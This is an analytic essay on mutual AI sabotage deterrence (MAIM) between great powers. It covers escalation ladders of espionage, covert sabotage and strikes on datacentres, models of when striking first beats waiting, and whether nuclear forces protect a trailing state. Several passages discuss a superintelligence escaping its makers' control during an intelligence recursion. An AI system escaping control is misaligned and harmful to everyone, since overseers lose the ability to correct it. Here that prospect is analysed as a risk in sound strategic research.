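# Preemption incentives and crisis instability in mutual AI sabotage deterrence

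## What is mutual AI sabotage deterrence, and what would make it unstable?

Mutual AI sabotage deterrence is an arrangement in which great powers restrain each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) named the best-known version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower can attack the other without being destroyed in return.

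*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes much the same world, which it calls Threat of Sabotage. In it, AI development goes slowly because countries threaten to interfere with one another's progress, and the threat alone may be enough. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI work. They rate the risk of war as high both in this world and in an open American race for AI supremacy.

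That rating points to the main worry about the arrangement, which is that a threat meant to keep the peace might push a frightened government to attack before it is sure it needs to.

### The argument of *Superintelligence Strategy*

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival can control it. If the rival keeps control, it could use the superintelligence to invent weapons. Some might let the rival coerce other countries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. Others might end nuclear deterrence, for instance by revealing the location of every missile submarine, and so give one state what they call a "strategic monopoly". If the rival loses control, the superintelligence endangers everyone, including the rival.

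Both outcomes are bad for the threatened government, so it does not have to judge how competent its rival's engineers are. The rival's promises also do little to reassure it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that American assurances of peaceful use would not comfort Russia.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the most likely route to either outcome is an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design their successors. In their example, a single AI does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and its owner makes 10,000 copies of it. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and a lead of a few months could become a very large one. They also think that a state that ran a recursion at full speed would probably lose control of it. Recursion is therefore their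 main example of a red line, a stated or implied threshold whose crossing is meant to trigger a response, though critics doubt that a recursion would give rivals enough warning.

The next step in the argument is that AI projects are easy to sabotage. Training the most advanced models takes enormous datacentres, and no one can currently defend an above-ground datacentre from hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could still sabotage it during construction, or later through hackers and corrupted insiders. Training runs also behave unpredictably even when nothing is wrong, so subtle sabotage could easily go unnoticed. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the supply chains for the best AI chips are fragile enough for a powerful state to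 block them for months or years.

Together, these two steps imply that a state will cripple a rival's project if it can and if it fears the project threatens its survival. The rival can foresee this and expects to lose the project before completion, so it never bids for dominance.

This last inference assumes that the leader would rather give up some AI development than risk a war. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, makes this premise explicit when it restates the argument with the United States as the leader and China as the threatened rival. A leader that would rather risk war will build anyway, and the rival must then decide whether to carry out its threat.

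According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state can expect an attack if any rival believes that its project poses an unacceptable risk. The word "believes" matters a great deal for stability because a mistaken belief could prompt an attack as easily as a true one. Much of the later dispute is about how a government would form such a belief and how much time it would have to check it.

### The ladder, the default and the promise of stability

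Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "maiming attack" for any attack meant to disable or delay a rival's AI project, and they place the options on an escalation ladder. The bottom rung is espionage against developers' messages, devices and buildings. The next is covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often. Overt cyberattacks on datacentres and their power plants come third, followed by kinetic attacks such as missile strikes. The top rung is wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

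Hendrycks and Khoja expect kinetic attacks to be unnecessary in most cases. They see the lower rungs of the escalation ladder partly as a way to communicate, because each step up shows the rival that alarm is growing and that worse could follow.

*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that MAIM is already the default. It argues that no treaty is needed because great powers can already spy on and damage each other's AI projects and have reason to do so; they only have to recognise this. A reader can accept that claim without accepting the paper's second one, that the resulting standoff is "potentially stable" if states maintain it through measures such as agreed escalation ladders and inspections.

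Hendrycks and Khoja describe the unmanaged default as "unstructured preemption" and present their proposals as a way to make it calmer. They see the calm as temporary and want it to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that they can verify.

### Who is arguing

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, wrote the fullest defence of MAIM in September 2025. They contend that critics blame it for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr questioned both the credibility of the threat and its effect on a crisis in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), an early criticism from RAND, an American policy research organisation with long experience of nuclear strategy. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis thinks that Hendrycks and colleagues describe the strategic problem correctly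 but that their remedy fails several standard tests of deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argue that MAIM lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence work. Jason Ross Arnold focuses on how badly rivals may misread each other in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which published Arnold's criticism in August 2025 and the defence a month later.

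Two of the RAND critics have since proposed alternatives. Michael Mazarr suggests mutual promises not to attack AI projects, backed by resilience at home. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience, so that an attack on AI would achieve less.

### Preemption and prevention

Strategists distinguish preemption from prevention, and the distinction bears directly on MAIM. Preemption means striking first because an enemy attack is believed to be imminent. The standard example, which RAND's *Striking First* (2006) also uses, is Israel's attack on Egypt at the start of the Six-Day War in 1967. Prevention means striking now because the balance of power is expected to get worse with time. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility, although no Iraqi attack was imminent, because it feared what Iraq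 might be able to do later.

*Striking First* places preemptive and preventive attack at the ends of a continuum, since both are offensive acts with a defensive motive. Its lead author, Karl Mueller, is also one of the RAND critics of MAIM. He returned to the subject in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), where he writes in a footnote that the two "have much in common". In the chapter, he identifies preventive attack as the path to war most relevant to the AI race.

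MAIM's proponents use both "preventive" and "preemptive". The abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy* refers to "preventive sabotage", while later passages refer to preemptive attacks. Hendrycks and Schmidt's TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, uses "preemptive sabotage". Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM "AI preemption" and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. By RAND's definitions, that action is much closer to a preventive strike like Osirak than to a preemptive one like the Six-Day War.

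Sabotaging an AI project has features of both preemption and prevention. If a finished superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else at once, finishing it resembles launching an attack, and a strike shortly beforehand resembles preemption. But a half-built project may stall or turn out to be a commercial product, so a state that attacks it is acting on a forecast rather than on evidence of an imminent attack. By the strict definitions, most maiming attacks would be preventive. RAND notes that international law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defence but usually does not accept preventive ones.

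### Crisis instability

Crisis instability is a condition in which each side gains by striking before the other does, so a crisis tends to turn into an attack. It differs from an arms race, in which rivals keep building because each fears falling behind. An arms race can go on for decades without any fighting, and two countries that have stopped building may still be in great danger if each keeps its few bombers parked in the open, where whoever attacks first destroys the other's. In AI, the arms race is the spending on chips, datacentres and researchers, while any crisis instability would come from how governments would act in a crisis.

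Critics of MAIM see two ways that week could go wrong. The simpler one requires only one frightened state. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could then block the attack. If so, a rival will lose its ability to carry out a maiming attack on a date it does not know. The rival is therefore tempted to attack while it still can, which strategists call use-it-or-lose-it pressure.

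The second way is mutual. Arnold describes a "preemptive spiral" in which each government expects the other to attack if it thinks superintelligence is close, and so decides to attack first. This strike is preemptive in the strict sense, because it is meant to forestall another strike. Rehman and colleagues, in a passage Mazarr quotes, warned of a similar danger, a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

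The spiral depends on the assumption that striking first brings some protection, which Arnold does not examine closely enough. Wrecking a rival's datacentres does not by itself stop the rival's hackers or missiles from wrecking one's own, so the first striker may only lose its project a little later. It gains if the strike also weakens the rival's ability to retaliate, or if even a short delay to the rival's project is worth the retaliation. Use-it-or-lose-it pressure needs neither condition, so it is the more robust of the two concerns.

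### Denial and punishment

Deterrence works by convincing someone that an act is not worth attempting. Deterrence by denial does this by making the act likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens harm in return. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) traces the distinction to the American strategist Glenn Snyder, who drew it in 1961. A locked door deters a burglar by denial, and the prospect of prison deters him by punishment. MIRI gives examples involving states, which can arm an ally so that an invasion would fail, or threaten sanctions so that even a successful invasion would not be worthwhile.

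MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, in which the threat is that a state's bid for dominance will be made to fail. Only the top rung of the escalation ladder, which involves threats against targets outside AI, is punishment. Strategists tend to regard credible denial as steadier and less escalatory than punishment. Abecassis objects that denial has to come close to guaranteeing failure when the prize is world dominance, and that sabotage would probably only delay a rival. Developers can restore a sabotaged model from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If delay is not enough to deter, the threatening state has to escalate towards punishment, which carries a greater risk of a wider war.

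Rehman and colleagues raised a related objection: a state loses its AI programme whether it halts or suffers a maiming attack, so the threat of attack gives it little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and reply that the threat would still force a determined racer to divert spending from research to protection. They add that the threat can be useful without stopping AI development. If rivals threaten to attack over the riskiest methods, especially recursion, a racer has reason to choose safer ones. This is a fair reply, but it defends a smaller achievement than the stalemate that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes.

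A country can also use both kinds of deterrence against a saboteur, by trying to make maiming attacks fail or by promising to retaliate for them. In a chapter on these kinds of deterrence, Mueller warns that when an attack takes few resources and carries little risk, even a tiny chance of success is reason enough to try. Some cyberattacks on AI projects would be that easy and safe to attempt, unlike a missile strike on another great power.

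### Three sources of pressure

The debate over whether MAIM would push states to strike early centers on three things. The first is fear of a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals could no longer defend their vital interests. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by Delaney, points out that such an advantage depends on the gap between rivals, since no fixed level of AI gives its owner supremacy if the other side is nearly as good. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a large gap is inevitable, partly because the follower could steal the leader's models, and Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. But Mueller's chapter cautions that, for deterrence, leaders' beliefs about the technology matter more than the truth about it.

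Unclear red lines are a second source of instability. AI improves in many small steps, and a government that does not know which step its rival would treat as intolerable may cross that line by accident. Hendrycks and Khoja think some ambiguity can make a rival more careful, whereas Abecassis thinks MAIM's main flaw is its lack of clear lines that outsiders could monitor.

The third is hidden progress. A state that cannot see into its rival's laboratories can judge a harmless project dangerous (a false alarm) or a dangerous project harmless (a missed alarm). Arnold worries that fear of a missed alarm will make governments too ready to act on a false one.

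Fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead gives a state its motive to strike. Without that fear, unclear red lines and hidden progress would hardly matter. A government that had it could still wait if it could see the rival's project clearly and both sides knew which step would bring an attack, but hidden progress and unclear red lines take away those grounds for waiting.

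## When does striking first look better than waiting?

A government that fears a rival's AI project can leave it alone, attack it now, or wait for better evidence and attack later if necessary. A small model shows what the choice depends on. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates, and its unit of loss is arbitrary.

### Striking or doing nothing

Let p be the chance that the rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, and L the threatened state's loss if it does. Let s be the chance that sabotage stops the rival's project. Let C be the harm to the state from striking, including retaliation, the risk of a wider war and diplomatic damage. The state suffers C whether or not the project was dangerous.

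A state that does nothing has an expected loss of pL. A state that strikes loses C for certain, and also loses L if the project was dangerous and the sabotage failed, so its expected loss is C + p(1 − s)L. Striking is therefore better than doing nothing when p is greater than C/(sL).

Suppose C is 20, s is 50% and L is 100. The state should strike if it thinks the chance of a decisive advantage is above 40%. If L is 400, the threshold drops to 10%. At that threshold, the state would be ready to attack a project that it thought had a 90% chance of being harmless.

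L is the loss that leaders expect, whether or not they are right, so it becomes very large if a state believes that a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that such a state may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first".

The threshold also depends on the method of attack. A covert cyberattack might cost 2 and work one time in ten, which gives a threshold of 20% when L is 100. A missile strike might work half the time but cost 60, which gives a threshold of 120%, so no amount of suspicion would justify it. If L rises to 400, the missile threshold falls to 30%. The model thus predicts covert sabotage well before missile strikes, as Hendrycks and Khoja also expect, but a sufficiently frightened government could still launch a missile strike.

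Mazarr doubts that a large strike would be worth it. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If so, a conventional strike has a low s and a nuclear one has an enormous C, so the threshold may be unreachable in both cases.

### Adding the option to wait

Now suppose the state can wait until it knows for certain whether the project is dangerous, and then strike only if it is. Let p be 50%, and let the other numbers return to their original values. Never striking has an expected loss of 50. Striking now has an expected loss of 45, with 20 from the strike itself and 25 from the one-in-four chance of losing 100 anyway. Waiting has an expected loss of 35, because half the time the project is harmless and the state doesn't strike.

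Fear alone does not change this result. If sabotage will work just as well later, and the truth will be known before it is too late to act, waiting is better than striking now for any p below 100% and any L.

The result changes if sabotage gets harder, perhaps because the rival buries its datacentres or because its AI becomes good at defending them. Suppose s falls to 20% by the time the truth is known. A late strike would then cause a loss of 20 and reduce the expected loss by 20, so it would have no net benefit. Waiting now has an expected loss of 50, so striking at once, with an expected loss of 45, becomes the best choice.

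| Expected loss | L = 100, s stays at 50% | L = 100, s falls to 20% | L = 400, s stays at 50% | L = 400, s falls to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never strike | 50 | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| Strike now | 45 | 45 | 120 | 120 |
| Wait, then strike only if the project is dangerous | 35 | 50 | 110 | 170 |

If a later strike would still be worth making and would succeed with probability s₂, striking now beats waiting when p(s − s₂)L is greater than (1 − p)C. The left side is what the state expects to lose by waiting, because a later strike would be less likely to succeed. The right side is what it expects to waste by attacking a harmless project today.

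If L is 100, an immediate strike looks better only when waiting would reduce the chance of success from 50% to below 30%. If L is 400, a fall to below 45% is enough. A government that thinks its survival is at stake will therefore strike immediately in response to a small expected decline in its ability to sabotage.

The window for striking can also close suddenly, if the rival finishes before the truth is known. Assume that s stays at 50% until then. Striking now becomes the better choice once the rival's chance of finishing first reaches two in three when L is 100, or about one in nine when L is 400. A large L doesn't by itself justify an early strike, but it creates use-it-or-lose-it pressure by making a state much less tolerant of delay.

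Small acts of sabotage could relieve some of this pressure. Suppose a covert operation adds 2 to the state's expected loss but slows the rival's project enough to keep s at 50% until the truth is known. With L at 100, the state's total expected loss is then 37, lower than the 45 for a full strike now. This is a point in favour of MAIM's escalation ladder, although the calculation assumes that the rival does not discover the operation and speed up or hit back.

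The model also makes waiting look better because, in it, a state that waits learns the truth for certain. The state gains less from waiting if more time would bring only more ambiguous intelligence.

### When each side fears the other's attack

So far, this section has covered only one state's decision. When two states can sabotage each other, each must also consider what the other fears. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem for nuclear war in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*.

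Schelling's example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may fear that the burglar is about to shoot, and the burglar may shoot because he expects the householder to act on that fear. Schelling asked whether such fears could compound through a "multiplier" effect, turning a small initial chance of attack into a large one even if both people reasoned correctly and understood their predicament.

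In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg, another economist at RAND, compared a state's outcomes from peace, striking first and suffering the first strike. He used them to calculate the state's "critical risk", the probability of an enemy attack above which striking first looks better than waiting. If peace has a loss of zero, the critical risk is the loss from striking first divided by the loss from suffering the first strike.

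For example, if a state loses 60 by striking first and 100 by suffering the first strike, its critical risk is 60%. If striking first would disarm the enemy and the state would lose only 10, its critical risk is 10%. A low critical risk is dangerous because, as Ellsberg noted, any warning system sometimes produces ambiguous signs of attack. He thought the mutual fear Schelling described mattered most when both sides had a low critical risk.

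Ellsberg applied the idea to a proposal to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would do great damage if the United States fired first, but they would be easy to destroy on the ground. Soviet leaders would therefore have more reason to fear an American first strike, and they would need less evidence that one was coming before they preferred to strike first.

Later theorists disputed the multiplier. James Fearon, a political scientist, reports in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that his colleague Robert Powell had found no such dynamic between rational adversaries. Fearon adds that if each side would attack only when it expected the other to, the governments could solve the problem by talking. He finds it hard to believe they would fail if coordination were all they needed.

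Fearon sees a more serious problem when each side would gain from a surprise attack. He compares this to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings do not help, because a gunslinger who trusts too much may be killed before he can retaliate.

Fearon shows that no peace will hold if the gain from striking first is larger than the two sides' combined losses from war, because at least one side will always want to attack. Suppose a state has a 70% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 30% chance if its enemy does, so that striking first is worth 40 percentage points. If each side's losses from war equal 15% of the value of what they are fighting over, the combined losses are 30%, less than the gain from striking first. If each side's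 losses equal 25%, the combined losses are 50%, and a stable peace is possible.

Fearon doubts that this extreme case has often occurred. He does not find European leaders reasoning that one side would attack whatever diplomacy achieved, even in July 1914, when they held strong views about the advantage of attacking first. Until then, they had lived in peace with the same weapons. He thinks first-strike advantages more often make other disputes harder to settle, by leaving fewer agreements that both sides would keep.

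### Testing the preemptive spiral

Arnold's preemptive spiral, in AI Frontiers, is a version of Schelling's problem with AI projects as the targets. It assumes that a government attacked first will be defeated. Whether this holds depends on what the government stands to lose, which could be its own AI project, its place in the race or its chance to sabotage the rival.

Suppose, in the case of the AI project, that the state would lose 100 if the rival attacked, and 20 plus any damage from retaliation if it struck first. If the rival's missiles and hackers are sure to survive and hit back just as hard, the state loses 120 by striking first, so even a government certain of an attack would do better to wait. If the first strike leaves the rival only a 30% chance of hitting back, the expected loss from striking first is 50. The critical risk is then 50%, meaning that striking first is better only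 if the chance of an attack is higher than that. For the spiral to start with these numbers, a first strike has to cut the rival's chance of retaliating to below 80%.

Destroying a datacentre might achieve that against a cyber force that relied on advanced AI running there, but not against missile submarines. Like the unprotected missiles in Ellsberg's example, such a force would be powerful if used first but useless if hit first. Arnold's spiral becomes more plausible as governments rely more on AI systems in a few exposed buildings for their sabotage. But the victim could still answer a cyberattack with missiles, so striking first would remain very risky.

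The incentive to strike first also depends on a state's place in the race. If each side destroys the other's datacentres, their ranking depends on who rebuilds faster. A trailing state might accept that exchange because the leader has more to lose. The leader has much less reason to start it unless it can prevent retaliation. The leader therefore has more reason to fear a first strike than the trailing state does, whereas Arnold's spiral requires both governments to want to go first. A state that left an attack unanswered would also fall behind, so it has a practical reason to retaliate, which makes its threat to do so more believable.

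If nobody attacks it, the only thing a state can lose by waiting is its chance to sabotage. This is the closing window from the one-sided model.

### Why promises may not help

War and sabotage harm both sides, so the two governments should be able to find a deal that each prefers to an attack. For instance, the government that is ahead could promise not to exploit its advantage. In his best-known argument, Fearon explains why such a deal can fail even when both governments understand each other perfectly.

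Fearon imagines a state that is about to grow stronger. It would gladly promise moderate behaviour today to avoid a war, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong enough to demand more. Its weaker rival foresees this. Even if the rival expects no invasion, it "fears the peace it will have to accept", in Fearon's words. If the expected shift in power is large enough compared with the losses from war, the rival attacks while it still can. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

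Powell gives a simple version of the condition in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Let Δ be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war, and let d be the share of the prize that fighting would destroy. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to fight now when Δ(1 − d) is greater than d.

Suppose two states are evenly matched, but one's chance of winning a war is about to rise from 50% to 100% (Δ = 0.5). The other prefers to fight now if war would destroy less than a third of what is at stake. A nuclear war would destroy far more than that, while a cyber campaign might destroy very little. On this account, the commitment problem can lead states to launch low-damage attacks over shifts in power far too small to lead them to total war.

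Powell also shows that first-strike advantages work through the same mechanism. A state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its enemy the chance to strike first, which itself shifts power. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe the choice as striking or letting the advantage pass to the opponent. Preemption and prevention share a cause here, although they differ in timing and legal status.

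This theory is difficult to apply to sabotage because Powell's model assumes that a war settles the dispute permanently. Leventoğlu and Slantchev point out that the theory does not explain how fighting removes the commitment problem, short of destroying one of the states. A maiming attack that delays a project by a year does not remove the problem. The rival rebuilds, its promises are no more believable than before, and the threatened government faces the same decision again.

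Oscar Delaney applies Fearon's argument to AI in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* Countries normally keep treaties partly because others would punish them for cheating, but a country with a decisive advantage would, by definition, be beyond punishment. Delaney argues that a rival's superintelligence need not be unacceptable in itself, since other countries might welcome a share of the wealth it produced, but that they have no reason to trust that they would get one.

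Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask what might make such a promise believable and identify two obstacles. First, a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today might look trivial beside the gains from world dominance, so an aggressive government could feign restraint until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. Second, a sincere promise from one president does not bind the next, and power may alter the intentions of the president who made it.

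Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reassurance when the rival is uncertain. A foreign government may doubt that AI can produce a decisive advantage at all, that the United States is on track to gain one, or that it would use one to threaten other countries' survival. If the rival gives the first a 70% chance, and each of the others a 70% chance given the one before, it puts the chance of the feared outcome at about 34%, already below the 40% threshold in the first version of the model. As Patell and Guest observe, reassurance then only has to keep the rival's estimate below its threshold for war. The promise may not even have to last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

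Fearon also mentions that a rising state may gain by giving away or limiting some sources of its new strength, because this makes an attack on it less attractive. In classical European diplomacy, for example, a state that gained territory was expected to let others make compensating gains. A government that shared advanced AI with its rivals would be doing something similar, though it would also give up much of the reason for racing.

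### Which states would attack?

The most direct study of these incentives is RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). It considers attacks connected with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can match or exceed human abilities. According to Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, the paper's framework has four variables: the character of the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of the available attacks, their costs, and how inevitable leaders think a conflict with the rival is.

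Most of this fits the strike-or-wait model. The shift in power determines p and L, the effectiveness of an attack is s, and the harm it brings on the attacker is C. The belief that conflict is inevitable is a new factor, but it has the same effect as a lower C. A government that expects to fight its rival sooner or later will not count all the harm from a war as a reason to wait, because it expects to suffer much of that harm anyway.

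According to Burdette and Demelash, the danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these gains to come quickly and the first country's lead to last. Import AI warns that government advisers who persuade leaders that AI could be immensely powerful might help them prepare, but could also make them more willing to attack.

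A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares three scenarios for preventive military action and concludes that the absolute probability of war is low. It also finds that an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than an attack to prevent one.

This second finding reverses the usual picture of MAIM, in which the trailing country sabotages the leader. Under the strike-or-wait model, the leader might be more tempted to strike for two reasons. A country that already has AGI knows roughly what the technology can do, so it has less reason to doubt that a rival's version would matter. It might also use its own AGI to make an attack more effective or to weaken the retaliation, which raises s and lowers C. The trailing country has weaker tools and has to guess what AGI can do.

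The leader's motive could in turn give the follower another reason to act before the leader has AGI, if it expects the leader to attack its AI projects after that. This would give Arnold's fear of attack a firmer basis, since the leader would have a real incentive to attack. Striking first would still make sense for the follower only if it left the follower better off after retaliation.

### Would a large enough prize always bring an attack?

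Some critics think the prize for building superintelligence first is so large that sabotage deterrence must fail regardless of other conditions. The "Jackpot Jinx" argument presents this as a payoff matrix. Each state can cooperate by developing AI moderately, defect by racing for superintelligence, or attack the other's project. The winner of the race receives an infinite payoff. The other state receives β, which can range from −100, roughly national destruction, to nearly the winner's payoff. In this model, racing always beats cooperating, and attacking also becomes more attractive than cooperating.

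Most of the matrix's problems come from the infinite payoff. Infinity multiplied by any nonzero chance is still infinity, so a state with a one-in-a-million chance of winning would have the same expected payoff as a state that was almost sure to win. The matrix therefore cannot rank two options that each leave some chance of winning, and moderate development may well leave some. The infinite payoff also makes the damage from retaliation irrelevant by assumption, although the dispute is about whether that damage can deter anyone.

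Deterrence becomes possible again if the prize is finite. Suppose a racing state expects sabotage to succeed nine times in ten, and expects to lose 50 when it does. Racing is worthwhile if the prize is 1,000, because the expected gain of 100 is larger than the expected loss of 45. It is not worthwhile if the prize is 400, because the expected gain is then only 40.

Leaving β open is a further weakness. The loser of the race has little reason to attack anyone if it ends up nearly as well off as the winner, but a very strong reason if it faces destruction. The matrix therefore cannot show that attacking is attractive without a value for β, and choosing that value means deciding how large L is. The matrix also cannot represent a conditional threat, which MAIM relies on.

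The argument is right that a larger prize requires more reliable sabotage to deter a racer, a point Abecassis also makes. In *The Manhattan Trap*, however, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race also imply a high risk of war between great powers. Those assumptions are that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. In the model, the more a leader expects to gain from dominance, the more its rival should expect to lose.

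*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race more carefully. It uses "preemption" to mean deploying AGI before a rival does, not attacking the rival. In its model of a nuclear standoff, waiting preserves peace, so each side is more reluctant to strike when war would be more destructive. In its model of the AGI race, one side's restraint does not lower the chance of a catastrophe, because the other side may go ahead anyway, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to deploy. This result depends on the assumptions that the winner dominates completely and that the loser lacks a credible threat of retaliation, which MAIM is an attempt to provide.

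Other models allow for more restraint. In one from RAND, each country decides whether to speed up by weighing the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks of going fast. The outcome can be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country races because it fears that slowing down would give the other a decisive advantage. But both countries could also decide that the risks outweigh the benefits. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds the accumulating dangers of misuse, proliferation and AI that does not do what its makers intended, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

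But shared danger affects the two sides differently. If a superintelligence would probably escape its makers' control, the leader has much less to gain by finishing it. The follower still has just as much to lose, so it will remain tempted to strike until it believes the leader has understood the danger and stopped.

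## How much would a state stand to lose if a rival pulled far ahead?

In the strike-or-wait model, a government's readiness to attack depends heavily on L, the loss it expects if its rival gains a decisive advantage. Nobody can measure L, because no country has yet had a large enough lead in AI to show what would follow. Hendrycks and colleagues think the follower's survival would be at stake. Some other scholars of war and deterrence think a country with nuclear weapons would lose much less.

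### How a lead could become decisive

Hendrycks and colleagues call superintelligence "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". Its owner could quickly get better weapons of many kinds, and a rival would not know which to prepare for. They compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

A rival far ahead in AI might build a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. The gravest threats would be to the country's secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces able to survive an attack and retaliate. AI might find missile submarines, track mobile launchers, run an effective missile defence, or generate deceptions so elaborate that leaders cannot tell what an enemy is doing.

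Partial successes could together remove most of a state's ability to retaliate. If a first strike destroyed 95% of a 500-warhead arsenal and a missile defence stopped 90% of the rest, the retaliation would fall from 500 warheads to two or three, though even that would be a catastrophe for the attacker.

A rival's lead in AI could also become an economic lead. If AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country's output will depend less on its population and more on its supply of advanced chips. Delaney adds in the IAPS review that the leader could use its AI to interfere with rivals' AI projects while turning its economic lead into an industrial and then a military one.

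All this requires a large gap between the two sides, and the gap today is measured in months. An intelligence recursion could widen it quickly. Suppose two countries are three months apart, and each makes progress ten times faster once it has automated AI research. By the time the follower automates its research, the leader has had three months at the faster pace and has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old one. The gap then stays that size if both keep the same pace, widens if the leader keeps accelerating, and shrinks if the leader runs into limits that the follower has not reached.

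The leading state could also lose control of its AI, which would endanger rivals whatever the leader intended. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that developers cannot rehearse the later stages of an intelligence recursion at full scale without risking the disaster they want to avoid, which rules out the usual trial and error. Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that officials in a race would accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

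### Why nuclear weapons might still protect the follower

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that a lead in AI would not give a state a decisive advantage. He notes that until nuclear weapons existed, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear state can destroy them without winning a battle, so a stronger country cannot safely invade it.

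North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. American superiority has not persuaded it to stop developing nuclear weapons. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another. For conquest to be possible, AI would have to help the attacker take away the victim's ability to retaliate, either by destroying its weapons first or by intercepting nearly all of them.

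A disarming first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. AI could improve the search, but the attack would still depend on thousands of machines and people all working as planned. If an attack required 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, every step would succeed only about 37% of the time.

A real plan would have backups for some steps, and a superintelligence might make each step more reliable. Fearon's deeper objection is that nobody could know the true odds of success. No country can test a disarming strike on a real enemy, so a leader would have to risk cities on an estimate from simplified simulations with incomplete information.

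The defender can also make its nuclear forces harder to attack. It can deploy decoys, and Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that picking out the real targets from all the sensor data may be beyond any computer. If AI makes submarines easy to find in the oceans, they could move to large inland lakes such as Lake Baikal, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them. A cyberattack on nuclear command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still need a physical attack. The defender can also disconnect more of those systems from outside networks.

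Fearon thinks a near-perfect missile defence is even less likely. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and an attacker can overwhelm the defence with decoys. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb that arrives by another route. Smugglers get huge volumes of drugs past determined governments, and Fearon asks why a state could not do the same with small nuclear devices. It could also release them from undersea vehicles near ports.

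This limits coercion as well as conquest. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can therefore win a nuclear crisis if it cares more about the outcome. A government whose survival was threatened would accept a very high risk. The leader could expect better results in disputes over marginal territory, where the follower has less reason to risk its cities.

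### Where the nuclear argument is weaker

Fearon's conclusion applies to nuclear forces that a state has arranged well, and rearranging them takes time. He accepts that AI could make existing forces more vulnerable, that the speed of the state's response would depend on politics and organisation, and that the resulting arms race would bring its own dangers. A sudden lead is therefore more worrying than a slow one, but the leader also needs time to build new weapons and train people to use them.

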